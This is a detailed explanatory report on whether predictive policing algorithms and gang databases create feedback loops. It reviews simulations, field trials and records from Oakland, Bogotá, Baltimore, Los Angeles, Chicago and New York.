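For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 go to B, with the same 10 and 11 percent rates as before. Officers discover 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The department keeps 10 percent of the discoveries from A, which is 9, and 90 percent of those from B, which is 9.9. The ratio is now 10 to 11, which matches the rates. Dividing each area's discoveries by its patrols gives the same ratio without discarding data. Survey statisticians use this kind of weighting when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample.

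The correction changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could apply it without access to a vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold place-based prediction software. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right split. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

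The department would need accurate records of where officers had been, and it would have to keep sending some patrols everywhere, because an area without patrols produces no discoveries to correct. The method also can't correct for a difference in how officers behave once they arrive. If they search people in A for reasons they would ignore in B, each patrol in A will find more crime even if residents of both areas offend at the same rate.

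### Why reported crime weakens the loop

Victims can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, so in the urn model, reported crimes add balls for both areas every day. If people are equally likely to report crime in both areas, these balls shift patrols toward the right split, while the crimes officers discover keep shifting patrols toward the area with more crime.

The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to two areas. One has twice as much crime as the other and should therefore receive 67 percent of the patrols. The remaining weight in each row goes to reported crime.

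| Weight on discovered crime | Long-run share of patrols in the higher-crime area |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the error is only about 6 percentage points, far from a runaway loop. Some error remains because discoveries count the area's extra crime twice, once through its higher rate and again through its extra patrols. If the two areas have equal crime, reported crime eventually brings the split to 50–50, even if the department also counts discoveries.

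Predictions of drug possession or illegal gun carrying are therefore much more exposed to this feedback loop than predictions of shootings, which should be fairly resistant to it.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used real police data to demonstrate the problem. They chose drug crime in Oakland because they could compare police records with a public health survey.

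They started with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the demographics of each part of the city. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many people in each place used drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

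Lum and Isaac put the police records into PredPol's published algorithm, a self-exciting process similar to the one in the Chicago contagion study but applied to places. For each day of 2011, the algorithm selected the parts of the city with the highest predicted drug crime for extra patrol. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

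This disparity came entirely from the original records, because patrols in that simulation had no effect on later data. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran another version in which police recorded 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm used the extra records in the next day's predictions, and the predicted gap between targeted places and the rest of the city grew. The simulation shows how a loop would affect the algorithm, but because the 20 percent figure was an assumption, it doesn't measure how much additional crime patrols discover.

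#### The vendor's objection

The Markup (2021) pointed out that Lum and Isaac used PredPol's algorithm but not any predictions the company had made for police. PredPol said it left drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighborhoods, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

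Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She wrote that the Oakland data included drug incidents that had not led to an arrest, and that any records would be biased if police attention or residents' willingness to report varied between neighborhoods. She also defended using people's homes to estimate where drug crimes happen, since about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession and research suggests that most drug use takes place indoors.

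PredPol's reason for excluding drug crime supports Lum and Isaac's point about drug records. But the Oakland results don't show how the company's software would perform with reports of burglary, car theft or assault, which depend much less on where police patrol.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) report in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that developers have also argued that patrols deter crime. If patrols prevent more crimes than they discover, police will record fewer crimes in targeted places and later predictions will direct officers elsewhere, which would partly correct the loop. Neither the urn model nor the Oakland simulation includes deterrence.

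### When victims report at different rates

Some bias remains when arrests are removed from the data. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a model that used only victims' reports, with reporting rates that varied by district. They based the simulation on Bogotá, Colombia, where a survey of about 10,000 people provided victimization and reporting rates for each of 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been crime victims in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had told the police.

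The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched these rates, then deleted the ones victims would not have reported. They fitted a model similar to PredPol's to the remaining crimes and each day marked the 50 one-square-kilometer cells with the highest predicted crime as hot spots. Since they had created the crimes, they knew which cells were the true hot spots.

Usaquén had the highest share of victims but the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. On average, the model predicted only 20 percent of the true number of hot spots there. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126 percent of the true number. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed about 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot.

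Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number. But the model still often marked the wrong cells within a district, because the survey could not show which crimes were missing from each cell. A simple moving average of past crime had similar problems, so they came more from the data than from the particular algorithm.

Patrols do not affect crime or reporting in this simulation, so it has no feedback loop. The distortion comes from victims' decisions and would exist even if police never acted on the predictions. It can also leave a neighborhood with too few patrols, whereas critics of predictive policing usually fear too many.

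It is hard to know which American neighborhoods would gain or lose patrols. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults when the victim and offender were both Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. Reporting therefore does not seem to be lowest in mostly Black neighborhoods.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing a neighborhood's crime records with those of neighborhoods that have similar patterns. Auditors could use unusual records to decide where to look, but the paper cautions that such a difference does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

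### A less predictable loop in Baltimore

Recent simulations with more realistic data have produced less clear-cut results than the urn model. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two simpler methods that mapped where past crimes had clustered. They ran eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the data included reported crimes or only those police detected.

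PredPol's patrols became less proportional to neighborhood crime over time in all eight settings, which is consistent with a feedback loop. But PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average than the simpler maps, so replacing it with an ordinary hot-spot map would not necessarily have reduced the bias.

The racial effect depended on which crime records PredPol used. With records of aggravated assaults, it increasingly directed patrols to Black neighborhoods, but with all recorded crimes, patrols shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings. In some runs, bias also shrank for a while as the pattern of crime changed, whereas the urn model drifted steadily.

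Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, so their simulation could not show the kind of gap between records and behavior that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. They also used the same reporting rate everywhere and assumed that patrols did not deter crime.

*FairSense* (2025) presents a method for simulating how unfairness changes over time in automated systems, including predictive policing. Like the Baltimore study, it assumes that police discover more incidents in the places the model selects. Such simulations can compare how different systems respond to a feedback loop, but they assume that the loop exists.

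### Training a model on New York's stops

A model that predicts which people have weapons has a different problem, which researchers call selective labels. Police learn whether someone has a weapon only if they search that person, so the data contain no outcomes for anyone else. Two studies of this problem used New York's stop-and-frisk records and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

#### How bias can survive a fairness correction

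Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied a common way to correct a model for racial bias. A data scientist sets a separate cutoff for each racial group so that the model wrongly targets the same share of innocent people in each. This correction can fail if the data scientist can check those shares only among people police stopped.

In an invented example, two groups each have 10,000 innocent residents, and a model gives both the same spread of risk scores. Police stop the 1,000 highest-scoring innocent people in group A and the 5,000 highest-scoring in group B. A data scientist then sets a cutoff for each group that flags 10 percent of the innocent people stopped. The model flags 100 people in A and 500 in B, or 1 percent of innocent residents in A and 5 percent in B. The model looks fair in the stop data because police stopped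 many people in group B who did not look very suspicious.

Kallus and Zhou trained a model on New York stops for suspected weapon possession and set the cutoffs so that it targeted 11 percent of innocent people in every group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, among those stopped | Estimate for the city's population |
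|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 11% | 11% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The last column depends on Kallus and Zhou's strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, residents would show the same grounds for suspicion as the people police had stopped. Officers presumably stop people partly because they look or act differently from others nearby, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The more reliable conclusion is that a correction can equalize error rates in police data but leave them unequal among the people to whom police apply the model.

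#### How biased searches can produce a favorable model

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed that biased searches can have the opposite effect. In their model, officers notice things that help predict whether someone has contraband but never enter the data, such as how nervous the person seems. Officers will also search Black people on weaker evidence.

Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people look identical in the records. In each group, 100 people act nervously and have a 40 percent chance of carrying contraband, while the other 900 have a 2 percent chance. Each group therefore includes 58 people with contraband. Officers search only the nervous white people but search every Black person. They find contraband on 40 of the 100 white people they search and 58 of the 1,000 Black people.

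A model without data on nervousness will rate white people with this record as much more dangerous. But the result depends on what the data scientist trains the model to predict.

| What the model predicts | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people police searched | 40% | 5.8% |
| Whether police search the person | 10% | 100% |
| Whether police search the person and find contraband, using everyone | 4% | 5.8% |

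In the first row, more bias against Black people makes the model more favorable to them, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the officers' bias. Arrest counts for drug or gun possession resemble the last row, because they don't distinguish people whom police never searched from people who had nothing. Bias reversal therefore can't be used to defend software that predicts crime from these counts.

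Rambachan and Roth also tested their results on New York stops from 2008 to 2013. They kept only stops that included a search and hid the officer's stated reasons from the model. They then deleted different sets of searches to imitate departments with more or less bias. The model's predictions changed as their theory implied. This confirms that the mechanism can operate in realistic data, but the researchers created the levels of bias themselves and chose what to hide from the model.

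A model can also treat a group more favorably than it would have with unbiased data and still be unfair to that group. The theory further assumes that officers record contraband honestly. If they plant evidence on Black people or ignore it on white people, the recorded outcomes will be biased.

#### The assumption that separates the two results

In interpreting their scores, Kallus and Zhou assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, being stopped is unrelated to having a weapon. Statisticians call such data missing at random. If the assumption holds, the model can correctly estimate the risk for each kind of record. The unfairness arises because the cutoffs come from an unrepresentative mix of records.

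Rambachan and Roth instead assume that officers act on unrecorded information that helps predict contraband. The people officers search then differ from others with the same recorded characteristics, so the model's risk estimates are inflated, though less so for the group that police search more indiscriminately.

Which assumption is closer to the truth in New York depends on how well officers' unrecorded hunches predict who has a weapon. If they predict this poorly, the data will be close to missing at random. Bias reversal becomes more likely as the hunches become more accurate. Stop forms can't settle the question, because they record neither the hunches nor whether the people police didn't stop had weapons.

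#### Retraining on selected outcomes

Both studies train a model once. In practice, a department might retrain it each year on the results of searches the previous version recommended. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies repeated retraining when the model determines whose outcomes are observed.

Researchers have proved that a model retrained only on observed outcomes can end up as different as mathematically possible from the model that complete data would produce. This can happen after a single round of retraining, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. If a model recommended searching only one type of person, its retraining data would never include evidence that it was wrong about the others.

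Valdrighi and colleagues proposed assuming the worst about each missing outcome, within a range known to contain the true probability. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the right one, and a narrower range gives a tighter limit. The method worked well in their lending simulations. To use it, a police department would need to know roughly how many of the people it did not search were carrying weapons, and it does not have that information.

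### When the loop follows a person

The urn model can also apply to people. Each ball represents an arrest on someone's record, and police divide their attention among people according to how many balls each has. A higher score then leads to more police contact, which can raise the score further.

Suppose Dan has four arrests and Eli has two, only because police patrolled Dan's street more heavily when the men were younger. The two now behave alike. Police stop them a total of 30 times a year, in proportion to their past arrests, and one stop in five leads to another arrest. Over the next year, Dan is stopped 20 times and arrested four more times, while Eli is stopped 10 times and arrested twice more.

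After a year, Dan has eight arrests and Eli has four. The ratio is still two to one, as the urn model predicts on average when crime rates are equal, but the gap has doubled from two arrests to four. If police visit the home of anyone with at least 10 arrests, this fixed cutoff leads to different treatment even though the ratio is stable, because Dan will qualify after two years and Eli after four.

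Several steps in this example are assumptions, and the evidence for the others is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Arrests raise a person's score | Documented for Chicago's list, which counted arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics |
| A score or label brings more contact | Partly supported in Chicago, where people on the pilot list were more likely than similar people to have a contact card; alleged in New York |
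| The extra contact produces arrests that count | Assumed; many stops lead to no arrest, and a jaywalking arrest does not ordinarily renew a New York gang label |
| Police divide their attention in proportion to scores | Assumed |
| Old arrests count forever | Assumed; Chicago's later versions scored only people arrested in the previous four years |
| Contact does not change behavior | Assumed; it might deter a person from crime or make his life more dangerous |

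The loop breaks if any of the first three steps fails. A department can also break it by leaving out from its model arrests that depend heavily on police attention. Chicago's final model dropped narcotics arrests, which would have weakened the loop, but it still counted weapons arrests.

Even without a feedback loop, extra police contact can make a score less accurate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines scores that count markers such as past arrests, and its main example is the tools that courts consult before trial. It compares two groups with the same rate of violence. In the more heavily policed group, people who will not commit violence have more markers on their records.

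Suppose 3 percent of people in each group will commit a violent crime, and a score flags 60 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else in the less policed group and 20 percent in the more policed group. About 16 percent of the flags are then correct in the less policed group, compared with 8 percent in the more policed one. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves people in the same order and adds no information about who will commit a violent crime.

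Pollanen assumes that heavier policing adds markers only to the records of people who will not commit violence. If it also adds markers to the records of people who will, the score will flag more of those people, and the gap in accuracy may narrow.

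## Evidence of feedback in police records and field tests

Some evidence supports each of the three links in a feedback loop: predictions affect enforcement, enforcement affects records, and records affect the next prediction. But none of the studies below follows a complete loop in one police department.

### The Los Angeles trial

The main field test of whether forecasts change who gets arrested ran in three Los Angeles police divisions from November 2011 to January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes the arrests. Each day an algorithm and a police analyst separately marked 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, where they expected burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. A random draw decided which map patrol officers received. Officers were told to patrol the boxes when they had time, and they did not know whether the algorithm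 or the analyst had chosen them. The algorithm was a self-exciting process, the same kind that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug records.

An earlier article, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, reported that with an average amount of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 percent on algorithm days and 3.5 percent on analyst days. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

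The table gives the racial breakdown of arrests, calculated from the trial's counts for these three groups. The counts are adjusted because one division had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

| Where police made the arrest | Map in use | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the three divisions | Analyst's | 5,470 | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Anywhere in the three divisions | Algorithm's | 5,325 | 41% | 46% | 13% |
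| Inside the boxes | Analyst's | 169 | 49% | 40% | 12% |
| Inside the boxes | Algorithm's | 326 | 56% | 34% | 10% |

Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference by race (*p* = 0.70 for the divisions and 0.40 for the boxes). The result for whole divisions is fairly strong because it rests on thousands of arrests, but the result for the boxes is much weaker because it rests on so few. In the Southwest division, where most of the box arrests happened, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's. The true share in the algorithm's boxes could be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than in the analyst's.

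Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled under the algorithm, but so did the amount of crime there. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The algorithm had apparently picked places with more crime, and officers did not arrest people more readily in them. Both maps existed every day, so the researchers could have run a sharper test by comparing the algorithm's boxes on days when officers received that map and days when they did not. The published tables do not include this comparison.

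The trial also can't detect bias that was already in the data, because it compared the algorithm's forecasts with those of an analyst who knew the same divisions and their crime history. If past policing had led both the analyst and the algorithm to pick the same streets, arrests would have looked alike on analyst days and algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest.

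The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the maps switched at random from day to day and a crime recorded on an algorithm day entered the history behind both maps. Most arrests would not have fed back into the forecasts, because the algorithm used only reports of property crime. The researchers warned that "pessimism may be warranted" if police applied such methods to arrests or to crimes that officers have discretion to enforce.

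Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the journal version that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors. Their ties to the company are a reason to want a replication, although anyone can recheck the tests using the published counts.

### What patrols do to crime records

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) made the comparison missing from Los Angeles, using an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people where PredPol marked 24 boxes per district for each shift. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to PredPol's forecasts. Officers then received new maps, but the software kept producing maps with the old formula in the background. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes that the same formula had selected but no officer saw. Jabri adjusted for each box's usual and recent crime, and for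 whether it was also on the new map.

| Outcome | Effect of sending the box to officers, per 1,000 boxes | Average per 1,000 forecast boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violent and property crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 |

These estimates show that the second link can work in either direction. Patrols seem to have prevented serious crime, which would lower a box's next forecast and send officers elsewhere. Patrols also increased shots-fired calls, which would raise the next forecast. Officers may have heard gunfire, or residents may have called when police were nearby. Serious crime fell by about five times as much as calls rose, so the loop in this jurisdiction was probably self-correcting, unlike the loop in the urn model, which leaves out deterrence.

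The forecasts did not use traffic incidents. If they had, the extra incidents would have drawn more patrols to the same boxes. Jabri concluded that the direction of feedback depends on which crimes police put into the software.

The racial results are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. Patrols increased arrests in traffic incidents more for Black people than for white people, relative to the number expected without patrols. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people and hardly changed among Black people. The two studies are compatible because the Los Angeles trial compared two maps, while Jabri compared forecast boxes with and without instructions to patrol them.

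Jabri's estimates are uncertain. The 95 percent range for serious crime runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of 5.8 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and the traffic result is only marginally significant. The police did not record where their cars were, so Jabri infers from the extra shots-fired calls that officers went to the boxes.

Jabri's data also show how often the forecasts moved. The software selected 1,924 boxes at least once over about nine months. It chose 48 percent of them for fewer than six day shifts, and 94 percent for 100 or fewer. A runaway feedback loop should eventually settle on the same few places. The 6 percent of boxes chosen for more than 100 day shifts might reflect feedback, but they might also have had steadily high crime.

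### Chicago's district centers

Murders in Chicago rose by about 60 percent in 2016, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Strategic Decision Support Centers*. In 2017, police opened the first Strategic Decision Support Centers, rooms in district stations where staff monitor crime and decide how to respond. Jonathan Lewin, who had run the Strategic Subject List, wrote in Drexel LeBow's *Chicago Police Department* that the centers used predictive modeling to inform daily deployment. This modeling was place-based, unlike the list.

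RAND's *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019) estimated that a district could expect 14.8 percent fewer robberies, 12.9 percent fewer burglaries and 4.1 percent fewer batteries after opening a center, according to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019). These estimates cover everything a center changed, including how quickly staff learned of incidents, so they can't isolate the effect of the forecasts. Police also opened the first centers in the most violent districts just after an exceptionally violent year, as the economics site VoxEU recounts, so violence might have fallen there anyway.

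The forecasting tool offers better evidence on the first link because it randomly selected which high-crime areas to show officers and which to withhold. Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, used this random selection to measure how closely each district followed the tool, and found that districts varied. A forecast in Chicago therefore did not reliably lead to the same amount of patrol, even in a program meant to improve how districts carried out the department's strategy.

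The same randomization could test the second link. Areas shown to officers on a given day and areas withheld from them should be alike on average, so any later difference in arrests, stops or crime reports would come from showing officers the areas.

Other research in Chicago suggests that technology can change enforcement as well as patrol. Piza and colleagues found that police responses to gunshot-detection alerts produced racially disparate enforcement compared with responses to ordinary calls, according to *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026). But gunshot alerts are triggered by something sensors have just detected, so the finding may not apply to forecasts.

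### An algorithm built to audit the police

In 2022 a University of Chicago team including Victor Rotaru and Ishanu Chattopadhyay published a crime-forecasting method that they also used to look for bias in enforcement. They divided Chicago into squares about 1,000 feet across. For each pair of squares, the algorithm estimated whether recorded crimes in one helped predict crimes in the other after a given delay. It evaluated about 2.6 billion connections and kept those that improved on predictions from a square's own history. The team trained it on three years of data and tested it on the next year, forecasting violent and property crimes about a week ahead.

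The method scored close to 90 percent on a measure called the area under the curve. This means that it ranks a square that has a crime on a given day above one that does not about nine times in ten. But in Chicago, fewer than half of the crimes it forecast happened, even counting those that came within a day of the predicted date. When forecasts of no crime are included, 93 or 94 percent of all forecasts were right. Crimes occurred in only 7 or 8 percent of cases, however, so always predicting no crime would have been right almost as often.

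Rotaru and his coauthors also used their model to study enforcement, separately from its accuracy. When they raised the crime rate in the model by 10 percent, predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighborhoods and fell in poorer ones. They then checked actual records from 2014 to 2017. Between February and the summer months, crime rose by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the richer areas and fell in the poorer ones, relative to the city average. They concluded that when crime increases, police shift resources toward wealthy neighborhoods.

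This result is the opposite of the usual worry about feedback, that rising crime counts bring ever more enforcement to poor neighborhoods. But the team had no data on where officers were, and arrests can change for reasons other than officers' locations. The wealthy areas included the Loop and the Near North Side, which have many shops and visitors, and a summer theft there may be easier to solve than a summer shooting on the West Side. The simulated changes were also only model predictions, since nobody raised the crime rate in an experiment.

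The study provides little evidence about whether police forecasts reinforce themselves, because police were not using its algorithm to direct patrols. It excluded drug crimes to reduce bias from selective enforcement. Chattopadhyay nonetheless told Cities Today that heavy policing of disadvantaged communities would inflate their apparent crime rates, and that the algorithm could not detect this.

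Jiang and colleagues tested how much such distortions affect forecasts. They took Chicago's crime records from 2022 to 2024, deleted half or all of the records from communities where one ethnic group was the majority, and ran a forecasting model on what remained. The model then generally missed more crimes in that group's neighborhoods and raised fewer false alarms there, except in Asian-majority communities. Deleting records from Black-majority communities changed the results most.

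That supports the third link, since different records led to different forecasts. But deleting half of a community's records is a far larger change than patrols are likely to cause. The study measured only what a model would recommend, and it assumed that forecasting errors affect residents in proportion to their share of each neighborhood's population.

### New York's own forecasting software

The NYPD tested commercial forecasting software from about 2012, then built its own. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute at New York University, requested records about the system in 2016 and sued to get them. The department disclosed that the system used complaints of seven major types of crime, shootings, and 911 calls about shots fired. The department said it had no audit logs showing who had created or viewed the forecasts.

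A strong feedback loop is less likely because none of the inputs is a count of stops or drug arrests. Shots-fired calls may still contribute to one, since they were the only input that rose with patrols in Jabri's study.

The missing logs are a bigger obstacle to research, because it is hard to test whether forecasts changed patrols without knowing which commanders looked at them. Comparing crime rates in forecast areas with those elsewhere would not solve this, because the software was designed to pick places where crime was already high.

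### Renewing a gang label

New York's gang database has a more direct mechanism for feedback than its crime forecasts, because police contact can extend a person's listing.

Before October 2023, reviewers could renew an entry based on "qualifying police contact". According to the NYC Department of Investigation, the inspector general asked the department to create a list of the encounters and arrests that qualified, which implies that reviewers had been working without one. If a street stop qualified, an officer could stop a man because he was in the database, and reviewers could then use that stop to keep him there.

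Under the narrower rule, a stop ordinarily counts only if it leads to an arrest for violence, a weapon or a crime that furthers the gang's activities.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the loop. Suppose police stop a man four times a year if he is unlisted and six times if he is listed. He commits no violence, but each stop has a 1 percent chance of ending in a weapon arrest, perhaps over a pocketknife. Over the three years before an adult's review, his chance of at least one such arrest is 11 percent with four stops a year and 17 percent with six. Being listed therefore raises his chance of renewal by about five percentage points. If any stop were enough for renewal, he would almost certainly be renewed at either stop rate.

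At those rates, he would also have less than a 3 percent chance of being renewed at two reviews in a row. According to the NYC Department of Investigation, police could relist him after removal only if he met the original entry requirements again.

The current rule still allows feedback in other ways. Police decide whether a crime furthered a gang's activities, and the label may influence that decision. If a listed man sells marijuana on his block, an officer may treat it as a gang crime, even if he would treat the same sale by anyone else as an ordinary one. The label could then make an arrest count that otherwise would not have, without causing any extra stops.

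The NYPD policy also does not specify that the arrest must have happened after the person entered the database. If reviewers accept older arrests, a label could last for years without any new police contact, because of stale information rather than feedback.

Auditors traced some renewals to sealed arrests, so an arrest can keep someone listed even when it does not lead to a conviction. No published record shows how often the listing helped cause the arrest.

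### Did gang listings replace street stops?

The men suing New York over the database claim that it took over the role of stop-and-frisk after the 2013 ruling in *Floyd*. Stops of people in the database could not have replaced the lost stops one for one. Annual recorded stops fell by about 494,000 between 2011 and 2013, and the database held 17,500 people in June 2018, so officers would have had to stop each listed person about 28 times a year to make up the difference.

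The timing also fits the claim poorly. The ruling came in August 2013, but 73 percent of the fall in annual stops between 2011 and 2021 had already happened by 2013. Police may still have turned to gang lists to watch the same neighborhoods more selectively, especially since Operation Crew Cut had begun in 2012. This weaker claim is plausible, but it needs evidence about whom police listed and when.

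More recent figures move in the direction that substitution would predict.

| Year | Recorded stops | People in the gang database |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15,102 | 16,141 (December) |
| 2024 | 25,386 | 13,989 (June) |
| 2025 | 26,405 | 8,563 (October) |

The database shrank by 47 percent while recorded stops rose by 75 percent. The narrower renewal rule and the clearing of overdue reviews probably explain much of the database's decline. Better reporting explains much of the rise in stops, which was a little over a quarter after adjustment for the court monitor's estimates of unreported stops.

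The two columns also measure different things, since one counts the stops made each year and the other counts the people in the database after additions and removals. A proper test of whether gang listing replaced stops would need the number of people added in each precinct each year since 2013. If it did, precincts where stops fell more should have added more names than precincts with similar gun violence where stops fell less.

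No such annual series is public. The department has agreed to publish yearly counts, which will help with future years, but testing the claim requires counts going back to 2013. The department could probably produce them, because it schedules reviews from each person's date of entry, and the inspector general found in 2023 that removal hid a person's name from searches without deleting it from the database.

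### Which records would settle the matter

The table sets out the evidence for each link and the records that could test it.

| Link | Evidence so far | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts change patrols | Measured in Chicago, where districts followed the tool unevenly; unknown in New York | Archived forecasts, viewing logs and the locations of police cars |
| Patrols change crime records | Estimated in Jabri's jurisdiction, with effects in both directions | Crime reports, stops and arrests in areas shown to officers and areas withheld at random |
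| Changed records alter the next forecast | Built into the formulas; simulated with Chicago data | The inputs to each forecast, saved before later corrections |
| A gang label brings more stops | Alleged in New York | Times of name searches, matched with stops and dates of listing |
| Those stops produce arrests that count toward renewal | Inferred | The reason for each stop and the charge that followed |
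| Arrests renew the label | Written into New York's policy and confirmed by audits | Renewal forms showing which arrest reviewers relied on |

Even with all of these records, if a place-based system randomly withheld an area for a single day, patrols on other days would still shape that area's records. To observe a feedback loop building up, a department would have to withhold some areas from the map for months while the software kept scoring them. Scores in the mapped areas would rise above those in the withheld areas if patrols were inflating the records, and fall below them if patrols mainly deterred crime.
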